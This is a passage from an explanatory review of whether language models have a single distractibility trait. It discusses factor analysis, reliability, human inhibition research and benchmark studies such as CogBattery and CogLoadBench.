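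The medical study by Vishwanath and colleagues, which used one clean score for each model, shows the difficulty. Its r² values for textbook excerpts against distractor sentences correspond to correlations of about 0.41 and 0.42. If its tests were as noisy as those in the example, both correlations would fall between the value expected from two unrelated weaknesses and the value expected from a single one. The tests' actual reliabilities may differ, and the interpretation of the result depends on them.

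This problem is easy to fix for language models. A researcher can split the clean questions at random into two halves and compute one drop in score from each, or use a new set of clean questions for every kind of distractor. The noise in the two drops is then independent, but each baseline is noisier unless the researcher adds questions. Splitting doesn't remove the effect of general capability, however. A model's true clean score still limits how far its score can fall on both tests, and that alone can make the drops correlate.

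## What a single trait would predict

Even with reliable scores and separate baselines, two distraction costs can correlate for several reasons. To tell the reasons apart, a researcher needs an explicit account of where a cost comes from. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to infer latent traits from test scores, provides one. For model i on test j it splits the cost into three parts:

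cost_ij = a_j·D_i + b_j·G_i + e_ij

D_i is the model's distractibility, a single number that is the same on every test, and G_i is its general capability. The loadings a_j and b_j are the same for every model and show how strongly the cost on test j depends on distractibility and on capability. The last term, e_ij, covers everything specific to this model on this test, including any lasting weakness for one kind of distractor and luck with the items. Costs, distractibility and capability are standardized across models to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. D and G are defined to be uncorrelated, so D is the proneness to distraction that capability does not account for.

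Suppose a long-filler test has loadings of 0.6 on distractibility and −0.6 on capability. The second is negative because more capable models tend to lose less performance. A model one standard deviation above average in both has a predicted performance loss of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is average. It is unusually distractible for its capability, but the loss alone isn't enough to show this.

The same equation works for any set of tests and traits. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as x = Lf + e, where x lists a model's scores, f its latent traits, L the loadings and e the errors. The error term can account for effects specific to one benchmark, such as phrasing that lowers certain models' scores, so that these effects distort the estimate of the trait less.

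If the test-specific parts of two different tests j and k are unrelated, the correlation between the two costs is

r_jk = a_j·a_k + b_j·b_k

Two tests with the loadings above would therefore correlate at 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Half of that correlation would come from distractibility and half from capability, but a researcher couldn't work out the split from the 0.72 alone.

### Four hypotheses

Whether distractibility is one trait depends on which terms of the equation are needed. The table below gives the correlation between two costs predicted by each of four rival hypotheses. The predictions assume noise-free measurements and test loadings of 0.6 on any distraction factor and −0.6 on capability, wherever the hypothesis includes them.

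| Hypothesis | Correlation between two costs | Correlation with capability held constant |
|---|---|---|
| One distractibility factor | 0.72 for every pair | 0.56 for every pair |
| Two factors, such as volume of text and competition with the target | 0.72 for two tests of the same kind, 0.36 for two of different kinds | 0.56 for the same kind, 0 for different kinds |
| General capability alone | 0.36 for every pair | 0 for every pair |
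| Separate task-specific weaknesses | 0 for every pair | 0 for every pair |

If distractibility had two factors, the volume of irrelevant text and its competition with the target, repeated filler and random Wikipedia passages would load on volume. Hard negatives, on-topic clauses in maths problems and conflicting Stroop words would load on competition. A novel-length context made up of hard negatives would load on both, so it would be a poor test for telling the two factors apart.

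Three of the four hypotheses predict that all the performance losses from distraction correlate positively. Finding that models which do badly on one distraction test also do badly on the others would therefore rule out at most one hypothesis. The last column is more informative, although it can't distinguish general capability from separate weaknesses. If only capability matters, a hospital choosing between two models should pick the more capable one and needn't run a distraction test, but if the weaknesses are separate, it has to test both with the kind of distractor they will encounter in use.

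A single factor is also hard to refute with only a few tests. Three tests have three correlations between them, and a one-factor model has three loadings to adjust, so it can usually reproduce the correlations exactly whether or not it is true. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail. With capability held constant, each correlation should be the product of the two tests' loadings. The products r₁₂·r₃₄, r₁₃·r₂₄ and r₁₄·r₂₃ each multiply the same four loadings, so they should all be equal. If tests 1 and 2 measured volume while 3 and 4 measured competition, r₁₂·r₃₄ would be about 0.32 and the other two products would be zero. So a study needs all four kinds of distraction test even to check for one factor, and more to estimate two factors well.

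### Holding capability constant

Suppose the performance drops that distractors cause on two tasks each correlate at −0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common. The two drops would then correlate with each other at (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64. On a scatter plot this would look like good evidence of a shared weakness for distractors, even though the correlation comes entirely from general capability.

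Correlations of this size with capability are realistic. In the medical study by Vishwanath and colleagues, clean accuracy correlated at about 0.76 and 0.70 with robustness to the two types of sentence, so clean accuracy alone would make the two kinds of robustness correlate at about 0.53.

A partial correlation is the correlation between two measures after removing what a third measure predicts in each. For two costs j and k and capability G, the formula is

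r_jk·G = (r_jk − r_jG·r_kG) / √[(1 − r_jG²)(1 − r_kG²)]

The numerator subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation left in each cost after accounting for capability. In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. If the two costs had correlated at 0.80, the partial correlation would have been (0.80 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.44. Predicting each cost from capability with a straight line and then correlating the prediction errors gives the same result.

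Kearns did something close to this using ordinary benchmark scores for 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the logarithm of the model's number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative.

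The remaining 0.48 could still reflect general capability, because size is only a stand-in for capability and, in these data, accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in a score. In the earlier example of two costs that share only capability, if size correlates at 0.7 with capability, each cost correlates at −0.56 with size. Holding size constant then leaves a partial correlation between the costs of (0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.48. The match with Kearns's figure is a coincidence, but a researcher could control for size in this way, find a sizeable correlation left over and mistake it for a trait.

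Averaging many benchmarks gives a better measure of capability, but some benchmarks contain long passages or superfluous details, and models may score well on them partly by ignoring that material. Holding the average constant would then remove some of the distractibility that the study is meant to detect. Since no formula settles which measure is right, the safest course is to report the result with both capability measures. The clean questions used to measure distractibility should be left out of the capability measure, because chance variation in scores on them would affect both.

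### Counting factors

With ten or twenty tests, there are too many correlations to judge by eye. Statistical software summarizes them with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in the scores each dimension captures. The first dimension is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. A dimension with an eigenvalue of 3 captures as much variation as three tests contain, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

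Even random numbers produce a first eigenvalue above 1, because some columns correlate by chance. Parallel analysis, which Horn published in 1965, takes this into account. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many models and tests as the real data, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones. With capability held constant, parallel analysis of the performance losses from distraction should find one factor if there is a single trait, two if volume and competition are separate, and none if only capability or task-specific weaknesses cause the losses.

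In Kearns's data, five factors had eigenvalues that exceeded those from the random tables, and the first eigenvalue was 11.70 out of a possible 19. After controlling for size, six factors exceeded the random tables, and the first eigenvalue fell to 9.34. Controlling for size therefore weakened the first factor but did not simplify the structure.

Parallel analysis can also indicate the wrong number of factors. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the failure rate at about 25%. In their own study of 591 language models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted the data poorly.

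Ilić and Gignac eventually chose a bifactor model, in which every test loads on one general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The narrower factor covered knowledge and most of the reading tests, with an average loading of 0.50. The fit was acceptable, but the model also allowed for extra correlation within three pairs of similar tests, which they picked after seeing the data, so it needs checking on new data.

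A bifactor model suits distraction because it separates the two loadings in the equation at the start of this section. The researcher analyses the performance drops caused by distraction together with ordinary benchmark scores. Every measure loads on capability, but only the drops load on distractibility. The benchmarks therefore define the capability factor, which lets the researcher estimate how much each drop depends on each factor. A factor computed from the drops alone could be any mix of the two.

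The factor model can also represent a compromise between the first two hypotheses, with a broad distractibility factor for all the performance drops and narrower factors for volume and competition. The size of the loadings then determines how useful a single distractibility score is. The score describes a language model well if the drops load at 0.7 on the broad factor and 0.2 on the narrow ones, but it leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know if those loadings are reversed.

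### How many models a study needs

The correlations in the table of hypotheses are exact, but real ones are estimated from a limited number of models. To calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r from n models, statisticians convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to correlations. The intervals for an observed correlation of 0.6 are as follows.

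| Models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 54, all independent | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| 54, equivalent to 23 independent families | 0.25 to 0.81 |

Amiraz and colleagues used seven models to compare passages. With that many models, the interval around an observed correlation of 0.6 includes every value in the second column of the table, so that result can't rule out any of the four hypotheses.

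The other two rows match the 54 models and 23 families that Hou and colleagues tested in *CogBattery*. Models in a family often share training data and design, and some are lightly modified copies of others. Five versions of a model with the same weakness provide much less information than five unrelated models. How much less depends on how alike they are, so the true interval should lie between the last two rows.

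Near-duplicate models are very common in public data. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed models with nearly identical scores, models that had since disappeared from the site, and models with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. Their results were much the same in two larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. Near-copies may therefore barely change the estimate while making it look far more precise than it is.

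The number of models a convincing study would need depends on how reliably it measures distractibility. If there is a single trait with the loadings assumed in the table of hypotheses, and the measures of distractibility are perfectly reliable, the expected partial correlation is 0.56. A researcher would then need about 24 independent models for an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. At a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation drops to 0.40 and the researcher would need about 47 models. At a reliability of 0.5, it drops to 0.22 and the researcher would need about 162.

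CogBattery's 23 families would be slightly too few even in the ideal case. New model families are scarce, so the practical way to strengthen such a study is to add questions. These numbers are also somewhat optimistic because they depend on the models being a random sample from a stable population. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the models on the market change quickly.

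### What factor studies of ordinary benchmarks found

Researchers have applied these methods to ordinary benchmarks since 2023. Their studies measure accuracy, not how much distractions reduce it, so they can't show whether distractibility is one trait. But they show how strong the general capability factor is and how much the number of factors depends on the analyst's choices.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these studies, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variation. The factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same factors.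 The small sample also made the estimates imprecise. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.73.

Ilić and Gignac found a higher average correlation of 0.73 and a dominant general factor. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a large general factor, using 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

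Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the highest figure, with the first dimension accounting for 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which has no error term and so treats all variation as potentially shared. Krakauer also notes that mixing old and new models inflates correlations, since early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. The same problem applies to distraction costs, where differences in release date can inflate correlations just as differences in age do among pupils.

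Krakauer therefore divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The first dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, but says that four models are too few to confirm this. Four models are also too few to show that a general factor exists, because if their scores on the four benchmarks were random, the first dimension would still account for more than half of the variation on average.

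These studies disagree about the number of factors, partly because they include different tests. Two of them also place the same benchmark, TruthfulQA, on different factors. TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people give a popular but false answer. This makes it the nearest thing in these studies to a test of resistance to habitual responses, although its questions contain no added distractor. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, it belonged to the reasoning factor, along with school mathematics. They suggest that a model may have to work out the answers on the spot, because stored knowledge can lead it to a wrong one. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to metabench, a dataset that Kipnis and colleagues published in 2025 with the answers of many models to individual questions. TruthfulQA loaded most strongly on a factor that the researchers called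 misconception resistance, while school mathematics was prominent on another. The researchers chose three factors because that number gave stable and interpretable results when they split the data at random.

The scale used for scores can matter as much as the choice of tests. In Kearns's data, a standard analysis of raw accuracies produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors. Kearns then built a statistical model that adjusts for language model size and converts accuracies to a scale similar to log-odds. This analysis produced three factors instead, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, and that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study probably was too.

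However, Kearns also analyzed the converted scores without including size, and the three largest factors had almost the same shares as with size included: 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale was evidently enough to break up the dominant factor. That weakens the argument about size, though the dominant factor did correlate with it. In any study of distraction, the choice between percentage points and odds ratios could likewise determine whether the effects of distraction seem to share one factor or several.

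### Is a factor a cause?

Even if a large, well-designed study held capability constant and found a single factor common to all the distraction costs, a sceptic could object that a factor only summarises correlations. Krakauer draws this distinction for human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the general factor in their scores is a statistical fact, but it is a further claim that a single capacity in the mind produces it. Several theories accept that the factor exists and reject this explanation of it.

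The oldest of these theories is Godfrey Thomson's, from 1916. He proposed that each test draws on many small, unrelated processes, and that test scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Suppose language models could have 100 unrelated flaws, such as confusing similar names or giving too much weight to the last number mentioned, and each distraction test triggered 60 of them at random. Two tests would share about 36 flaws, so the score drops they measure would correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. One factor with a loading of 0.77 on every test would fit these correlations almost perfectly, even though none of the models would have a general weakness for distractors.

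Other theories explain the same pattern differently. In mutualism, abilities start out separate and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For instance, a model that learns to track which number belongs to which person may more easily learn which passage answers which question.

Despite the objection, the hospital can use the factor to predict which model is safer without knowing what produces the factor. If a new kind of distractor also triggers about 60 of the 100 flaws, models that did badly on the earlier tests will tend to do badly with this distractor too. The prediction would be less reliable for a distractor that triggers an unusual set of flaws, or for a model whose developer had trained away only some of the flaws.

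Whether distractibility has one cause or many matters to anyone trying to reduce it, and correlations can't settle the question. Kearns accepts that the thesis's statistical results don't show that any capability causes a score, and suggests testing this by intervening on the circuits inside a model. Researchers can retrain a language model or switch off some of its components and then repeat exactly the same tests, which psychologists can hardly do with people. If distractibility comes from a hundred separate flaws, repairing one would reduce the performance drop only on the tests that trigger it. If it comes from a single common cause, weakening that cause would reduce every drop in proportion to the test's loading, so a test with a loading of 0.6 should improve twice as much as one with a loading of 0.3.

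## What studies of people found

Psychologists have disputed for more than two decades whether people have one general ability to ignore what is irrelevant, usually called inhibition, or several such abilities. Their tests include the Stroop task and many tasks with distractors, so their results suggest how a study of language models might turn out and where it could go wrong.

### Habits, distractors and old memories

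In *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, Friedman and Miyake (2004) gave 220 undergraduates nine tasks, three for each of three abilities that earlier researchers had called inhibition.

| Ability | Tasks | Reliability of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a habitual response | Looking away from a sudden flash; stopping a key press at a tone; Stroop | 0.72 to 0.87 |
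| Resisting distractors | Identifying a letter with conflicting letters on either side; reading a green word next to a red one; matching a green shape that overlaps a red one | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Resisting old memories | Recalling a second list of words from the same category as the first; learning new partners for familiar cue words; recalling words from only the latest list | 0.08 and 0.12 for two tasks, not calculable for the other |

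Most of the scores are differences, like the distraction scores of language models. The Stroop score, for instance, is how much longer people take when the word conflicts with the ink colour than when the word is neutral, such as "ship". It averaged 147 milliseconds.

No two of the nine tasks correlated above 0.23. Measurement noise explains only part of this, since for two tasks with reliabilities of 0.75, the usual correction raises a correlation of 0.23 to only 0.31. Friedman and Miyake attributed the low correlations mostly to skills specific to each task and unrelated to inhibition. They therefore used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher assigns tasks to factors in advance and software estimates how strongly the factors correlate, excluding whatever is specific to a single task.

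The habit factor and the distractor factor correlated at 0.67. The memory factor's correlations with them were −0.04 and 0.05, both indistinguishable from zero. The 0.67 correlation is the human result closest to the question of whether language models with more Stroop interference also lose more performance to irrelevant clauses and passages.

The estimated factor correlation of 0.67 is also imprecise. If every task had a loading of 0.45 on its own factor, two habit tasks would correlate at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, and a habit task and a distractor task at 0.67 × 0.20, or about 0.14. With 220 people, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.07, so the study had little power to tell a factor correlation of 0.67 from one of 1. A model that treated the factors as identical didn't fit significantly worse, but a model that treated them as unrelated did. Friedman and Miyake merged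 the two factors for the rest of their analysis.

If the memory factor's scores were mostly noise, as their reliabilities of 0.08 and 0.12 suggest, its near-zero correlations would mean little. Friedman and Miyake therefore used each person's recall without interference to predict their recall with it, and took the unexplained 32% of the variation as the measure of resistance to old memories. The correlations stayed near zero, but the new measure was not pure noise, because it predicted how well people remembered words while reading sentences and how often they had unwanted thoughts. The merged factor predicted neither, but it did predict everyday lapses of attention and the time people lost when switching between tasks. Friedman and Miyake concluded that psychologists had used the word "inhibition" too broadly.

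### A distractibility trait in daily life

The link to everyday lapses suggests that some people are more distractible than others outside the laboratory too. In *Establishing the attention-distractibility trait*, Forster and Lavie (2016) gave healthy people a questionnaire on symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Those who reported more symptoms tended to be more affected by distractors in two tasks, searching for a letter and classifying names. The lifestyle site Refinery29 reported in *This Personality Trait Measures How Easily Distracted You Are* (2015) that the first experiment had 93 participants, who described childhood behaviour such as fidgeting and not listening.

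This is weaker evidence for a single trait than it appears, because two measures of performance lost to distraction can each correlate at 0.3 with the same questionnaire and still be uncorrelated with each other. The link might also come from a broader ability. Meier (2021), in *Testing the attention-distractibility trait*, considered whether the trait could be separated from working memory capacity, roughly the amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. In language models, such a link might likewise come from general capability.

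The size of individual differences can also depend on the task. In *High Perceptual Load Makes Everybody Equal*, 61 people responded to a target while ignoring a distractor. When the target was easy to pick out, the distractor interfered more with people who described themselves as distractible. When the display was more perceptually demanding, the distractor interfered less with everyone and the differences disappeared, so a study using only the demanding version would not have found the trait.

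*A d factor?* proposes an account of human distraction much like the bifactor model. It suggests that a general tendency to be distracted may underlie several forms, including distraction by outside events, intrusive thoughts and mind-wandering, while other factors make a person vulnerable to one particular form. Someone with money worries, for example, might daydream a lot without being unusually bothered by noise.

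### The case against a single ability

The strongest challenge came from Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018), in *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?*. They gave young and old adults 11 established tasks, including two versions each of the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which a person responds to a central letter or arrow and ignores those around it. The tasks had good reliability but correlated only weakly with one another. Two factors, one for suppressing habits and one for resisting distractors, again described the scores best, but together they explained little of the variation.

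Older adults did worse than younger ones at suppressing habits but better at resisting distractors. That is hard to explain with a single ability, because ageing should then have changed both in the same direction. Rey-Mermet and colleagues questioned whether inhibition is a measurable trait at all.

Stronger correlations between tasks are possible in samples of about this size. In slides on 110 young adults, Rey-Mermet compares five inhibition tasks with three tasks that require people to keep updating a list of digits, letters or words in memory. Omega, the share of the variation in a combined score that comes from a common factor, was 0.67 for the memory tasks and 0.18 for the inhibition tasks.

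Yet low correlations, which are used as evidence against a single ability, can also appear between versions of the same task. Friedman and Miyake describe an earlier study in which 49 older adults took four variants of the Stroop task, using colours, figures, numbers and arrows. Correlations between the variants ranged from −0.13 to 0.22. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* reports that the letter and arrow versions of the flanker task can also fail to correlate. Few psychologists would conclude that people have a separate ability for each version of the same task, so the low correlations may come from problems with the scores.

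### Why robust effects can make poor tests

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) gives a reason to doubt the scores. The researchers tested about 100 students on four tasks of response control and 40 others on three further tasks, and retested both groups three weeks later. They point out that "reliable" has two meanings that can conflict. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly every study finds it, which is easiest when everyone shows it to about the same degree. Someone studying individual differences needs a test that ranks people in the same order each time, which requires people to differ. If people barely differ, even a careful measurement has low reliability in this second sense.

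The extreme case was a task with large letters made up of small ones. People consistently identified the large letter faster than the small ones, and the average advantage was similar in both sessions. But its reliability was 0, so the people with the biggest advantage in one session were no more likely than others to have it in the next. The Stroop effect, which one replication project had reproduced in every attempt, was more reliable, at 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups of students.

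For the slowing caused by conflicting arrows in the flanker task, the reliabilities were 0.40 and 0.57. In the first group, the response times used to calculate this slowing had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, so subtraction lowered the reliability here too. The typical error in one person's score was 15 milliseconds. If nothing shifted everybody's scores between sessions, a reliability of 0.40 implies that the standard deviation of lasting differences between people was only about 12 milliseconds. The same students answered a questionnaire on impulsiveness consistently, with reliabilities of 0.70 or higher, so they did differ in ways that a test could detect.

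Hedge and colleagues then showed how noise affects the correlations between tasks. The table gives four of these correlations before and after correction for unreliability.

| Pair of scores | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop slowing and flanker slowing | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Time needed to stop a response and failures to withhold one | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Time needed to stop a response and flanker slowing | −0.14 | −0.31 |
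| Time needed to stop a response and extra flanker errors | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The correction makes two of the response-control measures look almost identical, but it doesn't show that all the measures reflect one general ability. People who took longer to stop a response made more extra errors in the flanker task but slowed down less. Hedge and colleagues suggest that some people may favour speed over accuracy on every task. Their corrected figures are rough because the correlations and the reliabilities both come from small samples.

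Among the students in the study, the time needed to stop a response was unrelated to the Stroop effect, with a correlation of −0.06. But the paper also cites earlier work in which other researchers put Stroop words into the stopping task and found that people took longer to stop when word and colour conflicted. Two tests can therefore share a mechanism even if the people who do badly on one aren't the people who do badly on the other.

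### Better measures

One answer to the paradox is to redesign the tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with versions that encourage people to process the conflicting information instead of screening it out. One version was a flanker task, and another combined the Stroop task with the Simon task, in which the position of a stimulus conflicts with the side of the correct response. Both gave reliable scores for individuals in under 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues used 720 trials for each of their Stroop and flanker tasks.

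The low reliabilities of the standard tasks therefore come at least partly from their design. Reliable scores make a fair test of the single-ability hypothesis possible, but they aren't enough to confirm or reject it. Two reliable scores may still be unrelated, and a task that combines two kinds of conflict can't show whether people handle both with the same ability. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) still considered it unclear whether inhibition tasks truly lack correlations or whether noise hides them.

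### The argument in steps

The argument from the reliability paradox has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An effect that nearly everyone shows need not differ in size between people in any stable way.
2. If the stable differences on a test are small compared with its noise, the test will correlate weakly with other tests whether or not they measure the same ability.
3. So weak correlations between such tests cannot show that the abilities are separate.

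The large-letter result supports the first premise, and the second follows mathematically from the noise in the scores. However, the conclusion applies only to unreliable tests. Rey-Mermet and colleagues reported good reliabilities, so their weak correlations are harder to dismiss, although each task may still have measured mostly skills specific to it. The conclusion also doesn't support the idea of a single ability, because scores too noisy to show that two abilities are separate are usually too noisy to show that they are the same.

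### Which steps carry over to language models

The first premise also applies to language models. All 11 models in Wang's study showed interference from redefined words, but that doesn't tell us whether a new set of words would produce the same ranking, with Qwen2.5-7B again showing the most interference. The second premise is statistical, so it applies to models too.

Low reliability is easier to fix in tests of language models than in tests of people. Hedge and colleagues calculated that a study of two abilities that truly correlate at 0.5 needs 29 people if the tests are perfectly reliable and 84 if both have a reliability of 0.6. Psychologists often have to recruit the extra people, whereas a researcher who tests language models can add questions instead. A weak correlation between distraction's effects on two tasks would therefore be much better evidence of separate weaknesses if it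 rested on thousands of varied questions than if it came from a short session with students.

The boundaries between human abilities may not carry over to language models. Friedman and Miyake speculate that old memories are a separate case because they come from inside the person, while other distractions come from the environment. For a language model, an earlier turn of a conversation and a freshly retrieved passage are both text in the context. Task difficulty may also affect models differently. A perceptually demanding task protected people from distractors, whereas Yang and colleagues found that distractors harmed language models more on maths problems with more steps. Reasoning steps are not the same as perceptual demands, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that distraction has the same causes in people and models.

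Finally, models are not a random sample from a population. Friedman and Miyake's students had an average age of 19, and the researchers warn that a more varied group might show a closer relation between the abilities. Still, their correlation of 0.67 describes an identifiable group of people. Researchers choose which models to test, and that choice directly affects the result. Suppose the noise in a distraction cost has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the true costs of the chosen models also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. Replacing some of them with much weaker and much stronger models might raise the standard deviation of the true costs to 9 points, and the reliability to 81 / (81 + 9) = 0.9, without adding any questions. The correlation between two costs could also rise, just because the models differ more in general capability.

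## Do models that fail one test fail the others?

In Friedman and Miyake's study, students who were bad at suppressing a habit also tended to be bad at ignoring distractors. An equivalent study of language models would give the same models all four kinds of distraction test and correlate how much distraction lowers their performance on each. Searches turned up no such study.

Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing this with CogLoadBench. Each prompt contains a target problem and several others of the same type that the model should ignore. The problems are chains of statements such as "A becomes B", arithmetic word problems, or analogies whose answers carry a code that follows a hidden rule. Adding more distractors lowered accuracy quickly on the analogies, but a moderate number did little harm on the other two types. Making the distractors more similar to the target lowered accuracy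 on the maths problems and especially on the analogies, but not on the chains, probably because the question names the things in the target chain, which shows which chain to follow.

The harm a distractor does therefore depends on the task, but this doesn't settle whether the same models are the most distractible on each task. Distractors could hurt every model more on analogies than on maths, and the same models could still be hurt most on both. The main results are averages over five models, which would be too few for a correlation in any case. The five models come from only three families, since three of them are different sizes of Qwen3.

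Two other datasets provide more evidence about differences between models. One has many models but only two distraction tests, and the other has many kinds of distraction but only seven models.

### Stroop, flanker and go/no-go in 54 models

Hou and colleagues built CogBattery by adapting 13 human psychology tests to text. They ran it on 54 open-weight models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. They sorted the tests into five groups by origin: working memory, cognitive control, memory for past events, reasoning about other people's minds, and judging one's own accuracy.

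The control group contains the Stroop test, the flanker test and a go/no-go test, in which the model should respond to one colour word and not to any other. Stroop and flanker measure distraction as defined earlier. The go/no-go test has no distractor and measures whether the model can hold back a response.

| Test | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Accuracy when word and colour match | 97.6% | 92.6% |
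| Stroop | Accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Flanker | Extra errors when the neighbours conflict with the centre | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Go/no-go | Responses on trials where the right action is to withhold one | 21.4% | 25.4% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments in which people saw the stimuli on a screen and answered under time pressure. The models had no time limit, so the comparison is rough, but the Stroop gap is too large for the format alone to explain. On conflicting trials, people answered with the word 4.2% of the time and the models 37.6%, and all 23 families had a higher rate than people. The gaps on the other two tests could be due to chance. For flanker, the 95% interval for the difference between models and people runs from −0.6 to 13.7 percentage points.

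The flanker average combines two very different groups of models, which is why the models look nearly human on that test but very distractible on the Stroop test, as if the two weaknesses were separate. Hou and colleagues found that only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on the easy flanker trials, where the neighbours agree with the centre. Those 18 lost about 38 points of accuracy when the neighbours conflicted with the centre, almost exactly what the whole panel lost on the Stroop test. The other 36 must have lost about nothing on average, since the overall average loss was 12.5 points.

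Most of those 36 models were close to guessing even without a conflict, so a conflict could not lower their scores much. This floor effect, described earlier, would weaken any correlation between Stroop and flanker interference across all 54 models, even if one weakness caused both. On the Stroop test, 51 of the 54 models did better than chance on the matching trials, but a model can do that just by reading out the word.

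The largest models' results also differed across the three tests. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters had Stroop interference only 4.3 points above the human level, and none of them made a wrong response on the go/no-go test. Their flanker interference was 10 points above the human level, although only four of the nine exceeded that level. If size reduced one common weakness, flanker interference should have shrunk too. But nine models from six families are a small group, and the relation between size and interference was not reliable in a statistical model of the whole panel.

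### What the scores have in common

Hou and colleagues looked for common dimensions by reducing each test to one score per model, which gave a table of 54 rows and 13 columns. The scores measure overall performance, not how much distraction lowers it. For example, the Stroop score averages the matching and conflicting trials, so a model that always reads out the word scores 50%, as does one that answers at random between two colours.

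The first dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the 13 scores. It correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so it is largely the general capability that factor studies of ordinary benchmarks also found. After the researchers removed the part of each score that size predicts, the first dimension still accounted for 27%. This remaining shared variation need not reflect a cognitive trait, because models of the same size also differ in training data and in how well their developers tuned them to follow instructions.

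Parallel analysis also kept a second dimension, both before and after the adjustment for size. With rotated factors, the flanker test and the n-back test, in which the model judges whether the current letter matches one seen a few steps earlier, fell at one end of this dimension, and tests of wagering and of learning a word list fell at the other. That would be a strange combination if the dimension were resistance to distraction. The dimension was also unstable. When Hou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the model families and recomputed the factor, its similarity to the original ranged from 0.42 to 0.995, where 1 means identical.

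Hou and colleagues also ran a more focused check of whether tests from the same psychological group correlate more strongly. They took the average correlation between tests in the same group and subtracted the average correlation between tests in different groups. The difference should be positive if Stroop, flanker and go/no-go draw on one ability to control attention and the memory tests draw on another. Across the 13 tests, it was −0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.085 to 0.066.

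The best human comparison is a group of 345 people who had taken five of the tests. Their difference was 0.158, against −0.022 for the models on the same five. The gap of 0.18 has an interval from −0.10 to 0.37, so it could be chance. Individual pairs of tests do suggest that people and models differ. Repeating digits and the n-back test, both working memory tests, correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Repeating digits and the Stroop test correlated at 0.44 in models but 0.06 in a second group of people. Noise can't explain the weak correlations in models, because every score except the one for wagering had a reliability of at least 0.87.

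The researchers also tried to predict the scores of unseen models. They left out one family at a time and used the rest to estimate the broad first dimension. For each test, they predicted the missing family's score from its results on the other 12. The typical error was 1.56 times the standard deviation between families. Adding the family's results on tests from the same group reduced this to 1.52, an improvement of 3% with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. Both errors are large, so a model's overall level is a poor predictor of its score on a particular test.

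Hou and colleagues tried all 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes as the five psychological ones, and 14.6% predicted the missing scores at least as well as the psychological grouping. To see whether this comparison could have detected a real grouping, they simulated 100 sets of scores in which the tests clustered about as strongly as in people. In 97 of these, no more than 5% of the random groupings did as well as the true one. The 14.6% is therefore modest evidence that the models' scores do not cluster the way people's do.

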